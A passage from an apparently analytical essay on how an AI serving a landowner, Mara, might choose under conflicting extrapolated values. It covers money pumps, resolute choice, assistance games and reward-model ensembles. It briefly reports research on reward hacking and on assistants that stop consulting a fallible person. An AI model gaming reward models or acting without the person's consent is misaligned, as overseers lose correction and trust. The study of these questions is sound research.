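Acting now is worth 3 on both u1 and u2. If *c* is 0.4, waiting is worth (5.1, 3.1), so it dominates acting now. If *c* is 1, waiting is worth (4.5, 2.5), which is better than acting now only on u1, so the combined rule permits either. If *c* is 3, waiting is worth (2.5, 0.5), which is worse on both, so the AI should start at once.

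Waiting has value here only because the AI would act on what it learns. Keeping the land suitable for a car park has no value if no extrapolation would ever favor one, so the AI should not simply count the options that remain open. Reversibility is a more useful criterion for choosing between two permitted options. The AI could undo most of the mixed-use plan in a season, but the lodge needs foundations, which would be harder to remove.

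The same arithmetic undervalues waiting for Mara to decide. Suppose she will choose between the woodland and the homes within a year, and is equally likely to choose either. On u1 and u2, waiting for her is worth 4 − *c*, the same as waiting for a coin toss, and whichever she chooses, one of these functions will rank the result below leaving the land alone. An AI with a limit on the chance of such results would refuse to let her decide. But her decision, unlike the coin toss, can settle what she values, and the result would be worth 10 by the values she then holds. The AI should therefore treat her decisions about her own land as authoritative, not as gambles to evaluate.

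### Whether the AI has only postponed the weighing

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that a set of undominated options puts off the problem of comparing values without solving it. When the AI acts, it must select one policy, and Spizzirri sees three ways to do so. Weighting the values implicitly assumes the common measure that the set was supposed to avoid. Choosing arbitrarily means giving up the claim that the AI is aligned with anyone's values. Asking a person about every decision doesn't scale, and it also means inferring what ought to be done from what someone chose.

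An AI can choose an option without implicitly weighting u1 and u2. If it chooses mixed use when the woodland and the homes are also available, it cannot be maximizing a weighted average of the two, because no such average ranks mixed use first.

Whether an arbitrary choice is a failure of alignment depends on which options the AI is choosing among. The AI promised Mara that it would do only what all her extrapolations prefer to leaving the land alone. Choosing at random between mixed use and the lodge keeps that promise, but it would be a failure to choose at random between mixed use and paving the land.

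The AI also doesn't have to ask about every decision. It can save its questions for large changes, and one answer may settle many later choices, for example if Mara says she wants no permanent buildings near the road. Her answers provide data about her values, but because the land is hers, her saying yes also gives the AI permission. Her authority to give it is a moral and legal premise that the AI doesn't need to derive from her behavior.

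But Spizzirri is right that some weighing remains. Designers do part of it when they choose the default and the admissible set, and a secondary test adds more. Even the Nash bargaining solution, which needs no common scale, trades u1 against u2 when it ranks mixed use above the lodge.

Spizzirri mainly criticizes specifications that no longer update, because an AI's own actions can change what its objectives mean. After five years with cottages next door, Mara may mean something different by "homes for my relatives", and the numbers in her table may no longer describe her. The AI should therefore extrapolate her values again before it continues a long series of changes.

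### A money pump

A series of choices can also add up to a loss, even when each step is permitted. Suppose Mara's AI uses maximality alone and holds a contract for the improved woodland, worth (10.5, −1.5). Before any work begins, a contractor offers to exchange it for a contract for the homes. The contractor then offers to exchange that for a contract for the ordinary woodland, worth (10, −2).

| Exchange | Change on u1 | Change on u2 |
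|---|---|---|
| Improved woodland for homes | −12.5 | +11.5 |
| Homes for ordinary woodland | +12 | −12 |
| Both | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each exchange raises the value on one function and lowers it on the other, so maximality permits both exchanges. Together they leave Mara worse off on both functions. If the contractor repeated the pair of offers, each time with a woodland worth another 0.5 less on both functions, maximality would permit 25 rounds. The woodland would then be worth (−2, −14).

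Philosophers call this a money pump. The trader whom Bales, Cohen and Handfield describe, who pays ten cents and ends up with the original item, is caught in one too. As an argument against incomplete preferences, the pump relies on several premises:

- The agent ranks the improved woodland above the ordinary one, but ranks neither against the homes.
- An agent may choose either of two unranked options.
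- What an agent may choose at any point depends only on the options still ahead.
- An agent who foresees every offer may not end up, through a series of permitted choices, with something worse than it could have had.

These premises cannot all be true. Gustafsson defends a version of the third in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) and concludes that rational preferences are complete. Adopting Bewley's inertia means rejecting the second premise, which blocks the first exchange. Someone who wants to keep incomplete preferences could instead reject the third or the fourth.

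In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) distinguishes pumps that force an agent to lose from those that only permit it to. This one only permits a loss, since the AI could have kept the homes. Petersen proves that when outcomes are certain, no pump can force a loss on an agent whose preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, even if the agent never looks ahead. But Mara could still lose, because the proof doesn't rule out her AI making both exchanges.

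If leaving the land alone is the fixed default, the combined rule would refuse both of the contractor's offers, because neither the homes nor the woodland is endorsed over that default. But a similar pump can work among endorsed options. The AI could exchange a slightly better mixed-use plan, worth (3.2, 3.2), for the lodge, and then the lodge for ordinary mixed use. Mara again loses a little on both functions, though her loss is limited because every option the AI accepts still beats leaving the land alone on both.

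### Planning the whole sequence

If the AI foresees both offers, it can plan to keep the improved woodland, to exchange it for the homes and stop, or to make both exchanges. The first plan dominates the third, so maximality rules out the third. An AI that chooses a permitted plan and follows it therefore avoids the pump. Edward McClennen proposed this solution, called resolute choice, in 1990.

A resolute chooser rejects the third premise. If the AI had made no earlier choices, maximality would let it pick either the homes or the ordinary woodland, but partway through this sequence it must keep the homes. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, study an example with the same structure. They call a rule subtree perfect if its solution to a later part of a problem never depends on the larger problem around it. They prove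 that a rule for choosing among whole plans can be subtree perfect only if it ranks options completely. They consider the property desirable and warn against abandoning it without careful thought.

Under maximality, an undominated plan never requires the AI to act against a preference that all the functions share. Suppose a plan required the AI to take a dominated option at a point it had some chance of reaching. Replacing that step with the better option would improve the whole plan on every function, so the plan would have been dominated from the start. Following an undominated plan therefore only rules out some options that the AI could otherwise have taken, which is a small loss.

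Being resolute is more demanding under other theories. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, adapt an example in which someone using a different theory of risk scores one plan at about 1,125 and the best alternative at 1,000. At the plan's second decision, however, they score the step it requires at about 2,494 and the other available step at 3,000, so a resolute agent has to take the step it now considers worse.

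*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem with resolute choice, because a person's later selves must be willing to cooperate with the earlier ones. The selves might cooperate by ruling out certain decisions in advance or by obeying earlier recommendations to a limited extent. Designers could build such obedience into an AI. The AI would have to store its plan, including what to do after each chance event, and check every step against it.

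Huntley and Troffaes point out that following a complete plan is easier to justify for someone who cannot change their mind later, such as a person who instructs others in advance to carry it out. Mara's position is similar, except that she should be able to change her mind. The plan should therefore require the AI to stop if she objects. Otherwise the commitment that protects her from the contractor would also prevent her from stopping the plan.

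### Whole plans and single steps

Comparing whole plans soon becomes impractical. Three options at each of ten decisions give 59,049 plans, even without counting chance events. The alternative is to start with the last decisions, discard the options that the rule rejects there, and apply the rule again at each earlier decision to the plans that remain. Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, use this method to reduce twelve plans to four in one example. When the rule is E-admissibility, the method discards no E-admissible plan, because a plan containing a step that is not E-admissible at its own decision point cannot be E-admissible as a whole.

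The 2010 paper reports that, for both maximality and E-admissibility, working backwards selects the same plans as comparing all plans at the outset. These results concern sets of probabilities, but they carry over to sets of utility functions if every chance event has positive probability. They do not hold for security or the combined rule.

To see why, suppose someone will toss a fair coin before the AI decides how to use Mara's land. The coin has nothing to do with the land, but the AI could base its decision on the result. The table uses u1 and u2 without their averages.

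| Rule | Permitted once the coin has landed | Plans permitted before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Mixed use, woodland or homes | Any combination of these except mixed use both ways |
| E-admissibility | Woodland or homes | Woodland both ways, or homes both ways |
| Security | Mixed use | Woodland on one result and homes on the other |
| Combined rule | Mixed use | Any two of mixed use, woodland and homes, one for each result |

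Planting the woodland after heads and building the homes after tails is worth (4, 4) before the toss, so it dominates choosing mixed use after either result. Under maximality, an AI that works backwards keeps all three uses at each decision and then rejects only the plan for mixed use after either result, as it would if it compared whole plans. But under the combined rule, only mixed use survives at each decision, so an AI that works backwards selects the one plan that it would reject if it compared whole plans.

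The designers therefore have to say whether the whole plan must beat the default or each decision within it must. In this example, limiting the chance of ending below the default removes the conflict. Every plan with two different uses has at least a 50 per cent chance of a result that one function ranks below leaving the land alone. A limit of 20 per cent, for example, rules out all of these plans, so the AI chooses mixed use by either method.

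The conflict can also make an AI avoid information. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* holds that nobody should accept a loss to remain uninformed. Suppose an AI can choose between mixed use and the sealed left contract, which holds an improved woodland or improved homes with equal probability and is worth (5, 5). Under the combined rule, it signs the contract, but if it looked inside first, it would find a use that one function ranks below leaving the land alone, and would choose mixed use instead. An AI that expected this would give up almost 2 on both functions to avoid looking. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele discuss such problems for imprecise probabilities in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016). A resolute AI could look and sign anyway, and one with the limit would never sign, so neither would give up anything to avoid looking.

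### Remembering what the AI turned down

A plan cannot cover offers that nobody foresaw, such as the contractor offering the ordinary woodland after the AI has exchanged the improved woodland for the homes. Petersen proposes that an agent should never choose an option that is worse than one it knew it could have had earlier. An AI that follows this rule remembers the improved woodland and refuses the ordinary one.

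Petersen's proposal refines strong maximality, a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015). Strong maximality removes dominated options, then any option the agent considers exactly as good as a removed one. The second step makes no difference for Mara, since an option with the same values as a dominated one is dominated too.

The AI must remember every option it has refused, except those that another refused option dominates. If it remembered only the last one, the contractor could lead it from the improved woodland to the homes, then to mixed use, and finally to the ordinary woodland. At the last step, the AI would compare the ordinary woodland with the homes, find them unranked, and accept. The AI must re-evaluate its list of refused options if its extrapolations of Mara change. It also needs an exemption for cases where every remaining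 option is worse than one it refused.

Mara's AI is responsible to her for the whole series of exchanges, so a lost opportunity can affect its present choice. If it accepts the ordinary woodland, she can ask why it gave up a contract it already held for something worse under both her extrapolations. One might object that the woodland is no worse because of that earlier contract, and that a second AI with the same values but no such history could accept it. Both points are true, but the second AI would not have given up a better contract along the way.

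The remaining reply is to accept that permitted steps can add up to a bad result. This requires neither memory nor commitment, and it is sometimes reasonable. A person who leaves teaching for carpentry and returns ten years later at a lower salary may not have made a mistake either time. The reply is less convincing when the AI can foresee the loss and avoid it without doing worse by either function, and when Mara bears the loss and the contractor profits.

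### Whether the AI ends up with one utility function

Unranked options are not equally good, so no single utility function can represent the preferences in the money pump, as *Why Not Subagents?* also points out. But an AI that takes the homes and then refuses the ordinary woodland behaves just as if it were maximizing u2.

Petersen argues that this appearance is harmless, and compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as easily have chosen the water. In the comments, a critic replied that the agent still chooses a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences consistent with that plan. On this view, Petersen's agent still completes its preferences, but does so at the beginning.

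The objection is stronger against a fixed plan than against a memory of refused options. An AI whose plan is to keep the homes will refuse every foreseen alternative, much as a maximizer of u2 would. An AI that only remembers refusing the improved woodland may still exchange the homes for mixed use, which a maximizer of u2 would never do, because mixed use is better than the improved woodland on u2.

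Petersen also proves that surprise offers can only partly complete an agent's preferences. One version of the result applies when the options fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. Mara's original five options form three such classes, with the woodland and the homes each in a class of their own. Adding the lodge breaks this division, because the lodge and mixed use can each be compared with leaving the land alone but not with each other. A more general result still applies when there are no chance events. If the available options are all unranked against each other, and no other option dominates any of them, the AI's choice among them remains arbitrary.

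An AI that plans many decisions together acts more as if it had a single utility function. Suppose Mara owns two identical plots, and the values of what happens on them add up. Mixed use on both is worth (6, 6), but woodland on one and homes on the other is worth (8, 8). Maximality permits mixed use on a single plot but forbids it on both once the AI plans them together. As the number of separate decisions grows, the undominated plans come closer to those that maximize some weighted average of u1 and u2, much as they do when lotteries are available. An AI that plans far ahead and never chooses a dominated plan therefore acts almost as if it had weighted u1 and u2, even though nobody chose the weights, and to that extent Spizzirri's objection succeeds.

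Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent locally but do not fit any utility function. An AI that manages one plot and consults Mara before each large change would face few enough decisions at a time that it could make them without filling most of the gaps in her preferences.

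## What learning systems show about acting on agreement among candidate values

No AI system yet works out what a person would want after years of reflection, so nobody has tested the policy on real extrapolations. The nearest evidence comes from systems that learn from people's choices and hold several candidate reward functions, which give numerical scores to the things a system might do. These candidates describe what people choose now, so they aren't evidence of what Mara would want on reflection. But researchers can use these systems to see how a decision rule performs when a machine has to estimate the candidates from data.

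### When an assistant should ask

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that serves a person without knowing exactly what they want. Both receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a version in which the machine sees the person's past choices between pairs of options and then finds an alternative to their current plan. It can carry out the alternative, drop it, or let the person decide.

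The person often chooses wrongly between options that are close in value, because random errors affect how good each one seems. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant that is certain of such a person's values should never ask before acting. Suppose Mara's AI is certain that a plan is worth 3 to her and that leaving the land alone is worth 0. If she would accept the plan 90 per cent of the time, asking her has an expected value of 2.7, while starting at once is worth 3.

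Now suppose the AI thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 3 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −3. Starting at once is worth 0.6. If Mara makes the right choice 90 per cent of the time in either case, asking her is worth

$$0.6\times0.9\times3+0.4\times0.1\times(-3)=1.5.$$

The AI should therefore ask. But if she were right less than 60 per cent of the time, asking would be worth less than 0.6, and the AI would go ahead without her. In this model, an AI has to be uncertain to keep deferring to a fallible person, but uncertainty alone is not enough.

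Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 error-prone comparisons from an artificial person. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility function never asked. Assistants that kept a probability distribution over utility functions made similar decisions to one another, even though some used much cruder approximations than others.

In the game, Mara's answer matters only as information about what she already wants. Her decisions about her own land also have authority, so her AI should not stop asking just because it can predict what she wants better than she can.

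### What forced choices hide

Developers often train language models on judgments from people who must say which of two answers is better. They use many such judgments to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a new answer. Benavoli and colleagues consider what happens when a person cannot rank the two answers. They assume that someone with two utility functions who is forced to choose will average the functions, using a weight that varies a little from one choice to the next.

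Suppose the present Mara is already torn between u1 and u2, and her weight on u1 varies around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. She picks the woodland over the homes whenever the weight is above 0.5, which happens about 84 per cent of the time. She always picks mixed use over cleaning the well, since mixed use is better at every weight. A learner that assumes a single utility function would infer that the woodland is worth 5.2 to her and the homes 2.8, and that she picks the homes by mistake 16 per cent of the time. But she made no mistakes, because she could not rank the two options and had to answer anyway.

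The misreading matters because an assistant that is certain of its estimate does not ask people who make mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues therefore consider the usual way of collecting preferences flawed from the start.

Their proof uses an approximation that holds when the weight varies only slightly. It covers only this way of resolving a conflict, although they cite work that finds similar behavior under others. If Mara always used a weight of 0.6, her answers would be consistent, so she would not look irrational and the learner would have no sign that she was torn.

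### Allowing "I can't compare them"

Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let the person withhold a preference. In their multi-utility game, the person accepts a proposal only if it is better on all their utility functions, and otherwise keeps what they have. If the person applies this rule without error, no other action dominates asking them, whether or not the assistant knows their utility functions. If the person makes errors and the assistant is uncertain, whether another action dominates asking depends on the case.

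This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose Mara's AI knows both u1 and u2 and is considering whether to plant the woodland. If it asks her, she refuses, and the result is 0 under both. If it plants without asking, the result is 10 under u1 and −2 under u2. Neither result dominates the other, so maximality permits the AI to plant without asking. Benavoli and colleagues say that the assistant takes no action when its options are incomparable, but that is an additional rule, and it has the same effect as requiring endorsement over the default.

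Benavoli and colleagues simulated the assistant's decisions only for people with a single utility function. Separately, they gave a learning program 100 choices made by an artificial person with two hidden utility functions. The program recovered two functions that explained the choices but could not recover their scales, so the functions could be used to test for dominance but not to compute a weighted sum. They also gave the program the number of functions in advance. The guarantees may fail if the assistant and the person hold different beliefs about the world, a problem they leave for future work.

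Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, study what a system can learn when a person comparing two options may give any of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or the person cannot compare them. In their model, each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. If the first option is better than the second by *a* on u1 and by *b* on u2, the scores are as follows.

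| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The first is better | (*a* + *b*)/2 |
| The second is better | −(*a* + *b*)/2 |
| They are equally good | α |
| I can't compare them | γ\|*a* − *b*\|/√2 + β |

The constants α and β represent how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ represents the person's sensitivity to conflict. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.71, Mara is likely to give the answers we would hope for, with an 84 per cent chance of saying that mixed use is better than leaving the land alone and an 88 per cent chance of saying that she can't compare the woodland with leaving the land alone.

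But the last score measures how unequal the two differences are, and they can be unequal even when both favour the same option. If γ is 1, Mara has a 70 per cent chance of saying she can't compare a plan worth (10, 1) with leaving the land alone, although the plan is better on both functions. An AI therefore needs a good estimate of γ before it treats "I can't compare them" as a sign that u1 and u2 conflict.

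Such answers also make learning harder. Comparing the woodland with the homes gives differences of (12, −12), and reversing the order gives (−12, 12). "I can't compare them" is correct for both, but at the midpoint, (0, 0), the options are equally good. Drago and colleagues prove that, because of this symmetry, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases can have a convex training objective. A convex objective would ensure that training could not get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Their error bound therefore includes a term that does not vanish. They also assume that the designers know how many objectives the person has.

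Collecting these answers would still be better than forcing Mara to choose. It would show an AI where she is torn today, but not how years of conversation with her family would change her.

### Planning for the worst candidate

Some earlier systems planned cautiously under uncertainty about which reward function was right. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a system that treats the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. It infers which other functions the designer might have intended and plans cautiously across them. A robot whose designer thought only about grass and dirt can avoid lava, because lava is terrible under some of those functions.

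Later work applied a similar idea to language models using ensembles, which are groups of reward models trained for the same task. Worst-case optimization gives each answer the lowest score that any model in the ensemble assigns to it. Coste and colleagues (2023) argued that ensembles effectively reduce reward hacking, in which a system gets high scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that Coste and colleagues used synthetic preference labels, and reaches a less favorable conclusion using human ones.

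Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and its sample of the training text. They then fine-tuned each model into five reward models for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But on two of the tasks, reward models that came from different original models disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 new answers was best.

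Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to select summaries of Reddit posts, then measured how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the same language model without selection. The larger model preferred the selected summary 90 per cent of the time when the selection was made by an ensemble of five separately trained models, 87.3 per cent when the ensemble's members shared their original training, and 85.3 per cent on average when it was made by a single reward model. The simple mean was usually the best or nearly the best way to combine scores, and the worst-case rule was generally worse than the alternatives.

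Worst-case optimization is a form of maximin, so it needs a common scale. The usual training method fixes only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so each reward model's scores for that prompt can include a different arbitrary constant. This makes the lowest score across models meaningless, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to change the training to pull every model's scores toward zero. A test for endorsement over a default answer would not need this correction, because it would compare each model's scores for two answers to the same prompt, and the constant would cancel.

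A more recent test also found no advantage for caution. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, used five reward models to choose among 32 attempted solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The worst-case rule chose a correct solution 10.8 per cent of the time and the mean rule 10.0 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. However, the model that wrote the solutions was very weak, and only 41 per cent of the problems had a correct solution among the 32.

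None of these experiments tested the combined rule of maximality and endorsement, but they show a problem that affects any rule based on agreement.

### Errors that every candidate shares

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways training against an ensemble had distorted a language model's answers. When they trained for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with about 8 per cent in the human data. When they trained for summary quality, the summaries doubled in length. When they trained for factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. The ensembles in these tests used the mean score, but requiring unanimity would not have helped, since every member scored the changes as improvements.

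Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes a language model towards answers unlike any in the human data, and that the reward models all make the same mistakes when extrapolating to those answers. Their reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems have, and differed only in their random seeds. Some ensembles that use less compute have even less variety. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes one whose members share a single network and differ only in a final layer.

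Using models from different companies does not remove the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the models were unanimous, they were right about 91 per cent of the time, compared with the more than 99.9 per cent expected from nine independent judges of similar accuracy.

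Kohli summarizes the overlap as an effective number of independent votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number is

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}.$$

The nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so they counted as about 2.2 votes. Ten candidates with the same correlation would also count as about 2.2. If one shared mistaken assumption accounted for all ten candidates' errors, the correlation φ would be 1 and their agreement would count as only one opinion, since 10/(1 + 9) = 1.

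This formula measures how much we gain by averaging. For a policy that acts on agreement, it is more important to know how likely all the candidates are to be wrong together, and Afrin and Shihab point to work showing that correlations between pairs do not settle this. Suppose a plan would harm Mara. There is a 5 per cent chance that an assumption shared by all the candidates is false, in which case they all endorse the plan. Otherwise, each has an independent 5 per cent chance of endorsing it by mistake. The probability that all *K* candidates endorse the plan is

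$$0.05+0.95\times0.05^{K}.$$

The risk is 9.75 per cent with one candidate, 5.24 per cent with two and just over 5 per cent with ten. The second candidate provides almost all the protection, and adding more can never bring the risk below 5 per cent. If the errors had been fully independent, with the same 9.75 per cent chance for each candidate, the risk with ten would have been about one in 13 billion.

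The candidates' scores cannot reveal a shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, if ten candidates all value mixed use at 3, Mara may value it at 3, or she may value it at −1, with every candidate 4 too high. Only evidence from outside the group, or an assumption about how the errors arise, can distinguish these cases.

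### When one model predicts every extrapolation

Mara's AI would probably use a single model of her mind to predict the result of every idealization procedure. Suppose the model has learned from other landowners that people enjoy having visitors, but Mara values her privacy and would still do so after either kind of reflection. Mixed use would bring visitors, so its true value is −1 on both u1 and u2. The model predicts 3 on both, so the AI opens the land to visitors because it wrongly believes that u1 and u2 both endorse doing so. Adding more idealization procedures would not help if the same model predicted their results.

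If the two predictions are accurate, their agreement still lets the AI choose mixed use without taking sides between Mara's solitary reflection and reflection with her family, whether or not the predictors are independent. But the agreement is hardly any evidence that the predictions are accurate, so the AI should count them as one opinion about Mara when judging their accuracy.

Some agreement will be genuine, but the AI cannot tell from the predictions alone whether both versions of Mara like visitors because Mara does or because its model predicts that everybody does.

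A second model, built from different evidence about Mara, might expose the mistake. Suppose it also gives mixed use a value of 3 after solitary reflection, but −1 after reflection with her family. This disagreement makes the AI uncertain about u2 rather than adding a third extrapolation, and the AI should investigate before it acts. Kohli's results suggest that agreement between the two models would have been only modest reassurance.

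Evidence from outside the models is more useful, but it is harder to find for reflective values than for mathematics. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models that could have served as external standards. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the standards themselves disagreed on the open-ended prompts. Mara can provide some of the missing evidence by saying whether she likes visitors and describing how earlier conversations with her family changed her mind. But she cannot check a prediction of what she would want after thirty more years of reflection, and on such questions a mistake in the AI's model of her could go unnoticed in every extrapolation.
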